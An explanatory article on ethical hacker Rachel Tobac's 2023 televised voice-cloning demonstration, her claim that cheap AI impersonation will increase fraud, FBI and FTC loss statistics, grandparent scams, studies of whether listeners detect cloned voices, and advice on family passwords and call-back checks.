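# Rachel Tobac on AI voice cloning, deepfakes and the growth of fraud

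## Who Rachel Tobac is, and the 2023 call that cloned a reporter's voice

Rachel Tobac is an ethical hacker, someone who attacks organisations with their permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. She runs SocialProof Security, a Silicon Valley company that specialises in social engineering, or getting information, access or money by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. Since 2023 she has warned in posts, interviews and staged hacks that generative AI (software that produces text, sound or images on request) makes it cheap to impersonate a relative, a boss or a colleague, and that fraud will grow as a result. In her best-known demonstration, broadcast on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in May 2023, she phoned a correspondent's colleague and used a synthetic copy of the correspondent's voice to get a passport number.

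### Career and commercial interest

Tobac has a degree in neuroscience and behavioural psychology, and she told Jack Rhysider's hacking podcast, Darknet Diaries, that she has never written a line of code. As a student at Allegheny College, she trained a laboratory rat to press a lever when it heard the rapper T-Pain but not when it heard Ludacris. In New America's *A Human to Know* (2017), she compared that training to what she does to people on the phone. Her husband, Evan, already worked in security and persuaded her to visit DEF CON, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, to watch its social engineering contest. The organisers choose fourteen contestants from hundreds of applicants and give each a real company to attack. Each contestant sits in a soundproof glass booth in front of about 500 people and has 20 minutes to coax security details out of employees over the phone. Tobac came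 second in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Security Boulevard (2018) noted the last of these results in its recap of that year's contests.

People who had watched her in the booth began asking her to speak at their companies, and she founded SocialProof Security in 2017. By her account, Facebook, PayPal and Twitter were among the first clients, and the US Air Force and NATO came later. She has also advised the American government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced in *Welcome Our Cybersecurity Advisory Committee* (2021) that it would set up a Technical Advisory Council of hackers and researchers to hear directly from people doing front-line work. CISA's *CSAC Subcommittee Fact Sheet* (2023), from two months before the broadcast, and its *Subcommittee Fact Sheet* (2024) both list Tobac as a member of the council. All American Speakers' *Rachel Tobac*, a booking agency's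 biography, now describes that service in the past tense.

Tobac makes a living from the threat she describes. SocialProof sells video training, live events and penetration tests, in which a client commissions an attack on its own defences. The booking agency All American Speakers offers her keynotes on AI and voice cloning, and in 2024 it estimated her fee at $10,000 to $20,000. According to Sjouwerman (2019), in *CNN Says "Hack Our Reporter," and White Hat Rachel Tobac Does*, she has made training videos for the security company KnowBe4. Security vendors also host some of her talks. In *Fireside Chat and Live Hacking Demo*, a webinar from the identity verification firm 1Kosmos, Tobac described an attempt to get past the firm's own product with a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not. The attempt failed, and she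 said this made her really happy.

The *60 Minutes* segment has similar ties, which the programme disclosed. CBS News' *How con artists use AI, apps, social engineering to target parents, grandparents* (2023) reports that CBS hired Tobac for the demonstration, and that she had worked as a consultant for Aura, a company whose fraud-protection app appears later in the segment. These ties are a reason for care wherever a claim rests on her word alone, though they don't make her warnings wrong.

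### Impersonation before AI voices

Tobac impersonated people over the phone for years before voice cloning became useful to her. The basic tool is a pretext, a false identity and story, such as a confused new employee or a traveller who has lost a phone. Impostors often combine it with caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number or name other than the caller's own. Tobac told Darknet Diaries that spoofing costs her about a dollar, and that it remained possible in the United States because the phone companies would all have to adopt the same fix together. Spoofing lets an impostor place a call that seems to come from a number, but calls and texts to that number still go to its real owner.

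One of her jobs for a bank shows how far these methods went without AI. The bank hired Tobac to take over customer accounts, and created fake ones so that no real customer would lose money. Its support staff did not know they were fake. Tobac first tried the chat service, posing as a customer stranded abroad, but one employee after another refused to bend the rules. She then phoned, with the customer's number showing on the caller ID. The bank did not accept an address or similar facts as proof of identity, since anyone can look them up, but an employee offered to make an exception and accept pictures of identity documents. Evan forged the pictures overnight. Within two days the couple controlled every account on the bank's list.

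In 2019 Tobac did something similar to Donie O'Sullivan, a CNN technology reporter who had agreed to be the target. Roush (2019) relayed O'Sullivan's account in *CNN Business asked a hacker to steal a tech reporter's data*. Tobac learned from O'Sullivan's tweets which airlines and hotels he used, then called companies from what looked like his phone, with a voice changer in case she needed to sound like a man. A voice changer was enough because the people answering had presumably never heard O'Sullivan speak.

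A colleague is harder to fool because they know the voice of the person being impersonated. An impersonator can try to get around this with a voice clone, which is speech that an AI system generates from recordings of a person to sound like them.

### The *60 Minutes* call

Before the broadcast, Tobac had been posting on Twitter about scammers who posed as someone's grandson and asked for bail money. *60 Minutes* wrote to ask whether she could carry out a hack on camera that really fooled somebody. The programme wanted its correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi as the target. Tobac decided to go through Alfonsi's colleague Elizabeth, reasoning that colleagues often have as much information about us as we do.

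Both Alfonsi and Elizabeth consented in advance. Elizabeth knew that an attack was coming, but not when or where, whom Tobac would impersonate, or whether Tobac would use phone, email or text. CBS News called her an "unsuspecting colleague" in the broadcast, which was accurate about the moment the phone rang but left out that she had agreed to be tricked. If anything, the omission makes the result seem less impressive, since someone who has been warned ought to be harder to fool.

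Tobac found Elizabeth's mobile number on a business networking site, CBS News reported. She told Darknet Diaries that data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, list contact information for almost everyone. She also wanted a plausible reason for the request, such as upcoming travel, which people tend to mention on social media. She took clips of Alfonsi from *60 Minutes* videos on YouTube and put them into a voice-cloning app. When she typed a sentence, the app produced a recording of it in Alfonsi's voice. After some adjustment, she thought the clone would be credible on a phone call, though not perfect.

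Tobac arranged the call at about seven in the morning, while Alfonsi was still getting ready in her room. She took the head of the sound and lighting crew aside and asked that the crew have Elizabeth sit in for Alfonsi while they set up, so that the cameras and microphones would record Elizabeth's side of the conversation. Tobac then said she had to help her own team with something and went into the hallway with a laptop and a phone. She typed her opening line, set the call to display Alfonsi's number, called Elizabeth and held the phone up to the computer.

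When Elizabeth picked up, the cloned voice gave Sharyn's name and said, "Elizabeth, sorry, need my passport number because the Ukraine trip is on", then asked her to read it out. Tobac had kept the request to about a line because she had to type anything further while Elizabeth waited, and a long exchange would have exposed the delay.

Elizabeth didn't answer at first, and Tobac says the silence felt like hours. The voice sounded strange and rather far away, as a recording played from a laptop into a phone would, so Elizabeth was checking her screen to make sure the call really came from Alfonsi. The screen showed "Sharyn". Elizabeth said yes, she had it, and read out the number. She then asked when Alfonsi would be down for the shoot and whether she needed anything else. Tobac typed a reply, roughly that Alfonsi was just coming down, and ended the call as fast as she could.

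Some of the coverage left out the pause. Boing Boing's *Watch a scammer use AI voice mimicking and phone number spoofing* (2023) reported that the assistant complied "instantly and without any suspicion". In Tobac's own version, the listener noticed something wrong and checked, which makes it a weaker advertisement for her services than Boing Boing's.

### Three different "five minutes"

Accounts of the hack use the figure of five minutes for three different things. Tobac told Darknet Diaries that she gathered about five minutes of recordings of Alfonsi. CBS News reported that making the clone took about five minutes. Within two days of the broadcast, Tobac wrote in *Here's how I used AI to clone a 60 Minutes correspondent's voice* (racheltobac, 2023) that the hack took "5 minutes total".

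That total cannot cover everything. Before the call, Tobac also searched for phone numbers and travel plans, collected clips and adjusted the clone. If the cloning alone took five minutes, the total leaves no time for the call. Tobac does not say when she started timing. A criminal would have no camera crew to brief and no consent to obtain, so would presumably need much less time than Tobac spent but somewhat more than five minutes, though none of the accounts gives a measured time.

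The length of the recordings also affects who can be a victim. Unlike most people, Alfonsi has years of clear speech online. However, the amount of audio needed has dropped since 2023. For the 1Kosmos webinar, Tobac cloned the host's voice from about a minute of podcast audio before going on to a video version. Page reported in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (2026) that by November 2026 Jessica Barker of the security firm Cygenta estimated that 12 seconds, or even five, was enough for a very convincing clone. Barker also works in the security business, and her figures are an estimate, not the result of a listening test. Still, many people have at least a few seconds of speech in a single video on social media.

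### How much of the work the voice did

Elizabeth heard a familiar voice and saw a familiar name at the same time, so we can't tell from the call which of them persuaded her. Tobac did not repeat the call with only the cloned voice or only the spoofed name. The limited evidence suggests that the name mattered more. The voice made Elizabeth hesitate, and the name on the display convinced her. Tobac's explanation on camera also started with the display: "It says Sharyn." When Alfonsi asked whether someone who is not a public figure would be as easy to imitate, Tobac answered that anybody can be spoofed, but her example did not involve cloning. She said attackers who know that two people are related can get by with changing the pitch and modulation of a voice.

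The circumstances also helped. The real Alfonsi was in the building and due downstairs. The caller asked for Alfonsi's passport number, which Alfonsi had every right to ask for, and reading someone her own passport number is a much smaller step than wiring money to an unfamiliar account.

The cloned voice mattered too. If a stranger's voice had come from Alfonsi's number, Elizabeth would probably have asked who was speaking. The clone had to be good enough that a doubtful listener would check the caller's number instead of hanging up, and Tobac had also faked the number.

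Tobac told Elizabeth that "everybody would get tricked with that," and told Alfonsi that the target falls for it "every single time" she makes this type of attack. The broadcast showed a single call and gave no number of attempts. She has described a fair number of refusals on other jobs. The bank's chat staff turned her down repeatedly. At a technology company that wanted to know how news of its acquisitions was leaking, she failed when she posed as a journalist, and succeeded only after applying for a job there and questioning her interviewers. Neither of those attempts used a cloned voice, so they do not contradict her claim, but they show that people sometimes refuse a skilled impostor, so a claim of perfect success needs a published count to support it.

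The call does support the narrower claim that in May 2023 a person who could not program could use inexpensive apps and public information to pass as a specific individual in a short conversation with that individual's coworker. Some people objected to showing this on television. In a Twitter thread, RachelTobac (2023) advised people to confirm any alarming call through another means of contact and replied that the video was not giving criminals ideas, because they "already use this method in the wild". She did not name a case in the thread.

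## The argument that cheaper impersonation means more fraud

The *60 Minutes* call showed that a cloned voice can fool someone. Tobac makes the wider claim that as impersonation gets cheaper and easier, more people will try it and more victims will lose money. She has not set out her full reasoning in one place, but she gives each step in interviews from 2024 and 2025.

1. People accept a familiar voice, face or caller ID as proof of identity. At the 1Kosmos webinar in August 2025, Tobac described a video call in which the caller's name, face and voice all match, and asked, "Why would I not give you the password?"
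2. The tools cost little and need no special skill. In Science Friday's *OpenAI's New Product Makes Incredibly Realistic Fake Videos* (2024), a radio interview from that February, she said that cloning a voice took her less than 30 seconds. At the webinar she added that spoofing apps take no special skill either.
3. The personal details that make a story believable are public. Tobac said at the webinar that the answers to security questions are often on Google, social media or data brokers' sites, and that she can get the rest by phone.
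4. Criminals share their methods. By her account in 2025, they discuss on Telegram how to carry out these attacks and whom to impersonate.
5. Therefore more people can attempt impersonation. AI "makes it so much easier for us to hack", she told Science Friday.
6. Therefore more attempts will succeed. At the webinar she predicted more news stories about attackers using deepfakes on live Zoom, Teams and WebEx calls.

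If the first four statements are true, more people will probably attempt fraud. Whether more of them succeed also depends on how quickly the public becomes suspicious and whether the thieves can collect the money.

### How well the premises hold up

Tobac thinks a familiar voice disarms people, and Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported the same view from a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion. Tobac's own explanation emphasizes urgency more. She says that a rushed, emotional request sets off the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, "a half step faster" than the rational part can respond. Her example is a board member who is about to get on a plane, has a family emergency and needs a slide deck right now. Whether or not the neuroscience is right, much of the persuasion in that example comes from the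 story, and people could tell such stories before AI.

Cloning a voice takes much less recorded speech than it used to. AARP, the American organisation for older people, quotes an expert who says that eight years ago, cloning a voice for a scam took 20 hours of recordings. By July 2025, several commercial services needed only 15 to 30 seconds of speech, according to *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI* (Goldman, 2025).

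The claim about skill is most accurate for a scripted deepfake, a clip that someone prepares in advance and plays into a call. A live deepfake, which alters a face or voice in real time so that the impostor can converse, was harder in 2025. Tobac said at the webinar that a live face often shows a box around the head, which an impostor can blame on bad wifi, and that one of the free tools requires some coding experience. She said live voice cloning was even harder. In the Science Friday interview, though, she said that she could hold "a dynamic conversation" in a cloned voice and cited the *60 Minutes* call, which consisted of two short typed lines.

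That gap has probably narrowed. Tobac expected deepfakes to look far better within six months of the webinar. In December of that year, Lyu (2025) wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". AARP now says that chatbots that can hold realistic phone conversations are easy to produce.

Tobac had just demonstrated on a podcast how to get personal details that are not online. She used a voice clone to get the answers to the host's security questions from one of his childhood friends, which supports her advice that companies should stop using such questions. The evidence that criminals share methods is weaker, since she gave no examples of the Telegram posts, and not everyone who swaps tips uses them.

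### Sora, and how long people take to adjust

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that makes realistic video from a written description, in February 2024. Tobac told Science Friday that people had asked her a year earlier how long convincing AI video would take. She had guessed two years, but it took one.

She also argued that the public would need about three years to catch up. People assume that video is hard to fake, so they trust it more than a photograph. They slowly learned to suspect Photoshopped images, but still fall for them. If she is right, a new kind of fake works best in its first years and then less well, although it never stops working. Her prediction of more successful fraud therefore overlooks that the chance of success can fall as well as rise.

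Most of her examples in that interview had little to do with theft. She imagined one video of endless queues at a polling station and another of people in suits crowding around a cash machine, which could start a bank run. Neither would break OpenAI's rules against violence and celebrity likenesses, because the harm comes from the caption someone adds on social media. The example closest to fraud combined a Sora video of someone who resembles a company vice-president with a cloned voice asking for a wire transfer.

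The second version was more relevant to fraud against individuals. OpenAI's Sora app of autumn 2025 let users put real people into videos if those people consented. In Axios' *AI video apps are a scammer's goldmine*, from October 2025, Tobac warned that an extortionist could send a parent a fake video of their child. The app watermarked its videos, but users could remove the watermark. A generated clip cannot answer a parent's questions, so it would be more useful for supporting a threat than for replacing a conversation.

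Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, answered such warnings by saying that people were using ChatGPT to identify possible scams three times as often as adversaries were using it to run them. The comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI can only count the scammers it detects, and one scammer may write to thousands of people. But it does show that the same technology can make scams less likely to succeed.

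### A worked example of cheaper calls

A simple formula separates the ways AI could increase fraud. The expected profit from one attempt is p × L − c, where p is the chance of success, L is the victim's loss and c is the cost of the attempt. In the illustrative numbers below, which are not Tobac's, each successful call brings in $2,000.

| | p | c | Expected profit per call | Victims per 1,000 calls |
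|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | $25 | −$5 | 10 |
| Cheaper calls | 1% | $5 | $15 | 10 |
| More convincing calls | 3% | $25 | $35 | 30 |
| Cheaper and more convincing | 3% | $5 | $55 | 30 |

In the first row each call loses money on average, so a gang that did the sums would not make it. Cutting the cost to $5 doesn't make a call more likely to fool someone, but it makes the calls profitable, which gives the gang a reason to make thousands of them. The gang can also call people who are less likely to be fooled. It breaks even when p equals c divided by L, so it needs to fool one person in 80 at the old cost but only one in 400 at the new one. Tripling p, by contrast, triples the number of victims from the same thousand calls.

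The size of the theft determines whether thieves benefit more from cheaper fakes or more convincing ones. If a successful call would bring in $1 million, a 1% chance of success is worth $10,000, and saving $20 on the call is irrelevant. For a large corporate theft, the thief mainly needs a convincing fake. An app that costs a dollar matters most for small thefts in large numbers.

Some gangs also have little to save by replacing callers with software, because they use forced labour instead of paying wages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them.

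The thieves then have to collect the money. Suppose a gang's bank accounts and couriers can handle only 15 payments in the time it takes to make 1,000 calls. In the last row of the table, 30 people agree to pay, but the gang would receive only 15 payments, or $30,000 instead of $60,000. Further calls would add costs but no income until the gang found more accounts or couriers.

One case from the FBI report suggests that good accounts are scarce enough that thieves reuse them. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property followed instructions in a fraudulent email and wired over $1.3 million to a thief's chosen account. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a victim, whom scammers had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze,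 the receiving bank queried the transfer and the sending bank recalled it. In 3,900 such interventions in 2025, the FBI and its partner banks froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take. The amount frozen is still small compared with total reported losses of $20.9 billion.

The need for couriers also limits some fraud. A cloned voice can persuade a victim to buy gold, but a courier still has to collect it in person. The FBI counted about 725 complaints in which couriers collected gold or similar valuables, with losses of $311.8 million, or around $430,000 per complaint.

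This limit can loosen. A victim who pays in cryptocurrency doesn't have to send money to a stranger's bank account, and complaints involving cryptocurrency made up more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. AI may also help thieves get bank accounts. Tobac said at the webinar that criminals now discuss using deepfakes to get past banks' identity checks, and that AI tools produce fake identity cards that scan correctly.

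### Impersonation that needs no AI

Tobac's own description of Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers in the United States and Britain, is the best reason to doubt that AI changes much. Its members phone a company's help desk and pose as an employee. They ask the help desk to reset the employee's password and move the second login check to a device they control. Often they don't spoof a number, and instead say they dropped their phone in a toilet and are calling from a new one. Once inside, they may steal data or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but Tobac called the attacks "highly non-technical" because they begin with a simple phone call.

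A voice clone would add little to such a call, and Tobac did not need one to pose as O'Sullivan in 2019. Many companies hire outside firms to run their help desks, and she pointed out that those workers don't know the employees personally. She told Alfonsi that a change of pitch can be enough even to pass as a relative.

AI adds most when the listener knows the voice, as Alfonsi's colleague did. It may also make up for a shortage of callers. *The Scattered Spider Field Manual*, published by Trusona, a company that sells identity checks, describes Russian-aligned groups advertising on criminal forums for English speakers who can handle phone-based impersonation. If fluent callers are hard to find, software that speaks fluent English would remove that constraint. Tobac described a similar use of AI by North Korean applicants for remote jobs, who use voice clones to sound different and chatbots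 to seem comfortable in English. But Trusona also reports that two waves of arrests, in 2024 and 2025, did not noticeably slow Scattered Spider, so that group, at least, seems to have had enough callers.

Investment scammers also use AI chat tools to run thousands of personalised conversations at once, building trust over weeks or months, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article on the IC3 report. This fits the prediction of more attempts better than voice cloning does, though it involves written messages rather than a copied voice.

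### What the fraud totals can show

If cheaper impersonation were driving up fraud, losses should be growing fastest where impersonating a known person helps most, but the FBI's figures for the past three years do not show that.

| Losses reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
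| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion |

Business email compromise is fraud in which a thief poses as an executive, supplier or other trusted contact, usually by email, to redirect a payment. Losses from it rose by only 3% in two years, even though a convincing copy of the boss's voice should make it easier. Losses to government impersonation doubled, but cloning a particular voice would probably help little there, since few people know what a particular tax official sounds like. Investment fraud accounts for about half of the overall increase. These figures give little support to the idea that cloned voices explain the rise, but they don't rule out an effect from AI. Companies may have improved their defences as the attacks improved, and fluent AI-written messages could help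 any of these schemes.

Losses were also climbing before the tools arrived. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT, and grew faster over that period than in the two years after 2023.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, separately received reports of $3.5 billion lost to impostors in 2025, up from $2.95 billion the year before and nearly three times the 2020 figure. Some of the most costly cases began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuaded people to move their savings to "protect" them. The agency did not mention AI when it announced these figures in June 2026.

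The FTC received 3 million reports of fraud of all kinds in 2025, up from 2.6 million in 2024, while losses grew faster, from just over $12 billion to $15.9 billion. An FTC official attributed part of the increase in losses to a sharp rise in the number of people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. In the formula, L rose, which can happen without any increase in calls. The FTC's total also includes reports from other government agencies, so adding it to the FBI's would risk counting some victims twice.

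The FBI began counting cases involving AI in its 2025 report, which recorded 22,364 such complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. One year of data can't yet show whether these cases are increasing. In SecureWorld's breakdown, little of the money came from posing as someone the victim knew. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, while business email compromise accounted for just over $30 million, about 1% of all business email compromise losses.

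These numbers are probably too low. The FBI itself cautioned that they may be understated, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A case is counted only if the victim realises that AI was involved and says so, which is less likely when the clone is better. But the count may also include cases that did not involve AI. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI counted complaints that contained references to AI, and a victim who has read about voice cloning may blame it for a call from a human impersonator. SecureWorld's description of the total as "a floor, not a ceiling" is therefore too strong.

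Companies that sell protection publish larger totals. In *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, Ahmed (2026) counted more than 1,500 verified deepfake incidents in 2026, with direct losses of $1.5 billion and an estimated "reach" of 407.5 billion. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, and the article promotes one of its products. The reach is about 50 times the world's population, so it cannot be a count of people. The losses average $1 million per incident, compared with about $40,000 per complaint in the FBI's AI category, so the database probably captures large, well-publicised cases and misses ordinary ones.

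Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, against 150 in all of 2024, according to Goldman. Such counts can rise because journalists and companies report more cases, even if criminals commit no more. Of the $897 million in losses that Surfshark had recorded since it began counting, $401 million came from fake endorsements of investments by public figures. Those endorsements were advertisements to strangers, unlike the phone call to a colleague that Tobac demonstrated.

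The Consumer Federation of America gave a much higher estimate, that AI-enabled fraud actually cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation also estimated that total losses were a little over seven times what victims reported to the FBI. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million by the same factor gives $6.3 billion, so the estimate appears to be the FBI's count scaled up for under-reporting, with no new evidence about how often criminals use AI.

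## Calls from a relative in trouble

Tobac's advice to families is mostly about the family-emergency scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, or to speak for one, and asks for money. It is called the grandparent scam when the target is a grandparent. Because the victim knows the relative's voice, a clone should help more than in most frauds. But these calls worked before voice cloning, and it is hard to establish how many callers use cloned voices now.

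### From the first call to the courier

CBS News' *What it sounds like to be targeted by the grandparent scam* (2023), published the same week as Tobac's demonstration, describes a fairly typical case. A caller told Judy and Ron Attig that their grandson had had an accident and needed money to get out of jail. A courier working with the callers came to their door, and they gave him $7,600. The supposed grandchild in these calls usually says he is afraid to tell his parents, and his plea for secrecy keeps the victim from contacting the people most likely to know where he really is.

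The "grandchild" may say very little. In AARP's podcast episode *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams*, Jonathan Anderson, who teaches computer security at Memorial University in Canada, described a common tactic in which the caller says he is in jail and asks the grandmother to talk to his lawyer. A second person then comes on the line and answers her questions. A gang using a cloned voice therefore needs only a few scripted seconds of it, rather than a live conversation.

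The callers later asked the Attigs for another $17,000. By then a bank teller had warned the couple, so they recorded the call. They also gave the authorities doorbell-camera footage of the courier. The courier's phones led investigators to a ring that had stolen from at least 70 older people. A court convicted the courier, but the ringleaders fled the country, and the Attigs never got their money back.

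Tobac gives similar examples. On Darknet Diaries, she described a caller who clones a grandson's voice, or just changes pitch, and asks for $1,500 for bail. At the 1Kosmos webinar, she described a caller posing as a nephew who was in jail and needed $10,000 in cash after a crash that injured a pregnant woman. She called this story one of the most common in voice-clone attacks but gave no count.

### Why frightened people pay

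Tobac uses the term "amygdala hijacking" to describe how the amygdala reacts slightly before the rational brain. The phrase comes from Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence*, and fraud trainers have adopted it. In *What's an amygdala hijack?*, Sullivan interviewed one of these trainers, who works for the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits.

The science behind "amygdala hijack" is real but covers less than the phrase suggests. Goleman drew on Joseph LeDoux's experiments with rats, which showed that a sound can reach the amygdala by a short route that bypasses the auditory cortex. That may help explain why people jump at a scream, but it doesn't readily explain why they pay bail. The nephew's story is frightening because of its meaning, and the cortex has to work out what the words mean before there is anything to fear. The short route also saves only a fraction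 of a second, so it doesn't readily explain why the rational part of the brain often fails to catch up in the hours a victim may have between the first call and the courier's arrival.

Explanations that don't rely on anatomy fit better. Marti DeLiema, who studies the psychology of fraud at the University of Minnesota, told AARP that criminals want people to process information superficially. Truth-default theory, which *When fakes feel real* applies to deepfakes, holds that people assume they are hearing the truth unless something gives them a reason to doubt it. A frightened person is unlikely to look for such a reason because other things seem more urgent.

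Jane Dean, aged 72, described this state in PBS News Hour's *How to recognize and block AI-powered scam attempts* (2026). She had always watched for red flags, but on the phone with scammers who posed as Amazon and then as the Social Security Administration, she said, "my red flags did not work." She sent $26,000 and was about to send about $30,000 more when her bank manager looked up the address and found an empty house on a building site. In her case and the Attigs', a bank employee who was not frightened spotted the fraud. So Tobac is probably right that people in this state need a very simple routine, even if her neuroscience is imprecise.

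### How often the caller uses a clone

Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Phoenix, told Congress in 2023 that she answered a call from an unknown number and heard her daughter Brianna sobbing that bad men had her. A man took over and demanded $1 million, then lowered the demand to $50,000 in cash. Another mother who was there called 911 and told DeStefano that the emergency service knew of an AI scam like this. DeStefano couldn't believe this because the voice, the sobs and the way of speaking all sounded like Brianna's. She eventually found that Brianna was safe at home, and she paid nothing.

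Her testimony is good evidence that she believed she was hearing her daughter, but much weaker evidence that software produced the voice. She identified it by ear, and the 911 service could say only that such scams existed. A similar doubt applies to the case of Jay Shooster, a consumer-protection lawyer whose father nearly paid $30,000 in bail after a call that seemed to come from his son. According to The Decoder, Shooster suspects that the scammers cloned his voice from 15 seconds of a television interview. That is plausible, but it is his inference. Bob Sullivan, who hosts the AARP podcast, said in 2023 that the evidence so far amounted to "scattered anecdotes".

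An actor on a bad line could have produced much the same effect. Anderson pointed out that phone connections are noisy and weaken certain frequencies, which hides the flaws in a clone. A bad connection or sobbing would also hide the flaws in a human impression. The listener also knows from the story whose voice to expect. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, found that people can recognise someone they know well even when that person's way of speaking varies. A parent who has often heard a child whisper, shout and cry may therefore accept a voice that sounds a little wrong.

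*The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* includes interviews with older people in Hong Kong who described such calls. One thought that an impostor sounded very like their son and passed the phone to their wife, who agreed. Neither could have told from the sound whether the caller was using software or just had a similar voice. Another interviewee could more easily tell that the caller was an impostor, because the real son always spoke Shanghainese at home and the caller didn't.

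Criminal cases suggest that gangs can carry out these scams without cloning voices. Federal prosecutors charged more than a dozen people in 2025 with defrauding hundreds of grandparents of over $5 million. CBS News did not mention AI in its summary of that case or in its report on the ring that robbed the Attigs. Some callers may have used it, but nothing in these reports suggests that the thefts depended on it. In Australia's "Hi Mum" scam of 2022, criminals sent texts instead of calling, posing as the recipient's child who had lost their phone and urgently needed money.

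The nearest thing to an official count also comes from Australia. CHOICE's *AI voice scams* reports that the National Anti-Scam Centre had received fewer than five reports since 2022 in which it suspected scammers of cloning a voice or video. Like the FBI's count of AI complaints, this 2024 figure probably misses cases, and it is a poor guide to 2026, now that clones are better. Lyu wrote in December 2025 that some major retailers were receiving over 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. Those calls went to shops, but they make it likely that families now get more AI-generated scam calls than they did in 2024. We don't know how many more, because none of these sources separates clones from actors in a representative sample of calls.

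### What listeners can hear

Experiments can at least show whether a clone can fool people. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 speakers' voices with the commercial service ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener said "same" for 100% of these pairs. The median was 83% when one clip was a clone of the speaker, and 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

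That last number matters for the argument about actors because, even with clean audio and no panic, listeners sometimes mistake one person's voice for another's. A gang that phones hundreds of families doesn't need a good match every time, though a clone would still be far more reliable than an actor.

In a second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to two groups of 50 people in Britain, using 40 real voices and a clone of each. The second group also heard AI voices that were not cloned from any particular person.

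| | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second group | 72% | 70% |

Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues could sometimes tell real voices from AI ones, while those in the study by Lavan and colleagues barely could. The materials may explain the difference. Lavan's team gave the software about four minutes of speech per person, while Barrington's used only two recorded responses. Lavan's team also removed breaths and background noise from every clip, which took away clues that a voice was real. More recently, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) described synthetic voices as indistinguishable from real ones for typical listeners. *Short-Term Perceptual Training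 Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make the listeners better at spotting it.

All of these people were listening to strangers' voices, but a grandmother knows her grandson's. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. The strangers tended to prefer the clones. The friends rated the clones lower than the recordings, or at best about the same, for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Friends apparently notice something, but rating a voice's trustworthiness is very different from deciding whether to pay a friend's bail.

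Anecdotes about the early tools support this. Anderson thought a clone of his voice sounded quite a lot like him, but his wife thought it sounded like a computer imitating him. A scammer using the cloned voice of Steven Miles, then premier of Queensland, called Miles's friend Dee Madigan, an advertising executive in Sydney, about an investment. She found the voice slightly robotic but told CHOICE it definitely sounded like him. Unlike a frightened relative, she already knew the call was a scam.

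Barrington and colleagues suggest asking the caller open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though the team could not fully separate the effect of scripting from that of clip length. The advice made sense when scammers could only play prepared clips. It is less useful against software that can hold a conversation, and a scammer can avoid the questions entirely by having a "lawyer" take over the call.

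### A family password or a second channel

If relatives can't detect a fake voice by listening harder, they need another test. Many advisers recommend a password that relatives agree on in advance and that anyone calling for help must give. CHOICE suggests one for people who are particularly worried. On PBS News Hour, security specialist Aenea Vannoni recommended both a password and calling back. In Vannoni's version, the suspicious person slips the word into the conversation and checks whether the caller responds as agreed.

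In her racheltobac post after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Tobac wrote that a verification word would suit some families and that those families should use it. But she prefers a second-channel check, which means confirming the request through a different contact method that the caller did not supply. An aunt, for example, could text her nephew, call his usual number or message him on Instagram. Tobac told 1Kosmos that she prefers this because most people who have just heard that a nephew is in jail can't calmly ask for a verification word, and some families give theirs away. She says she has found them in hashtags and Facebook posts.

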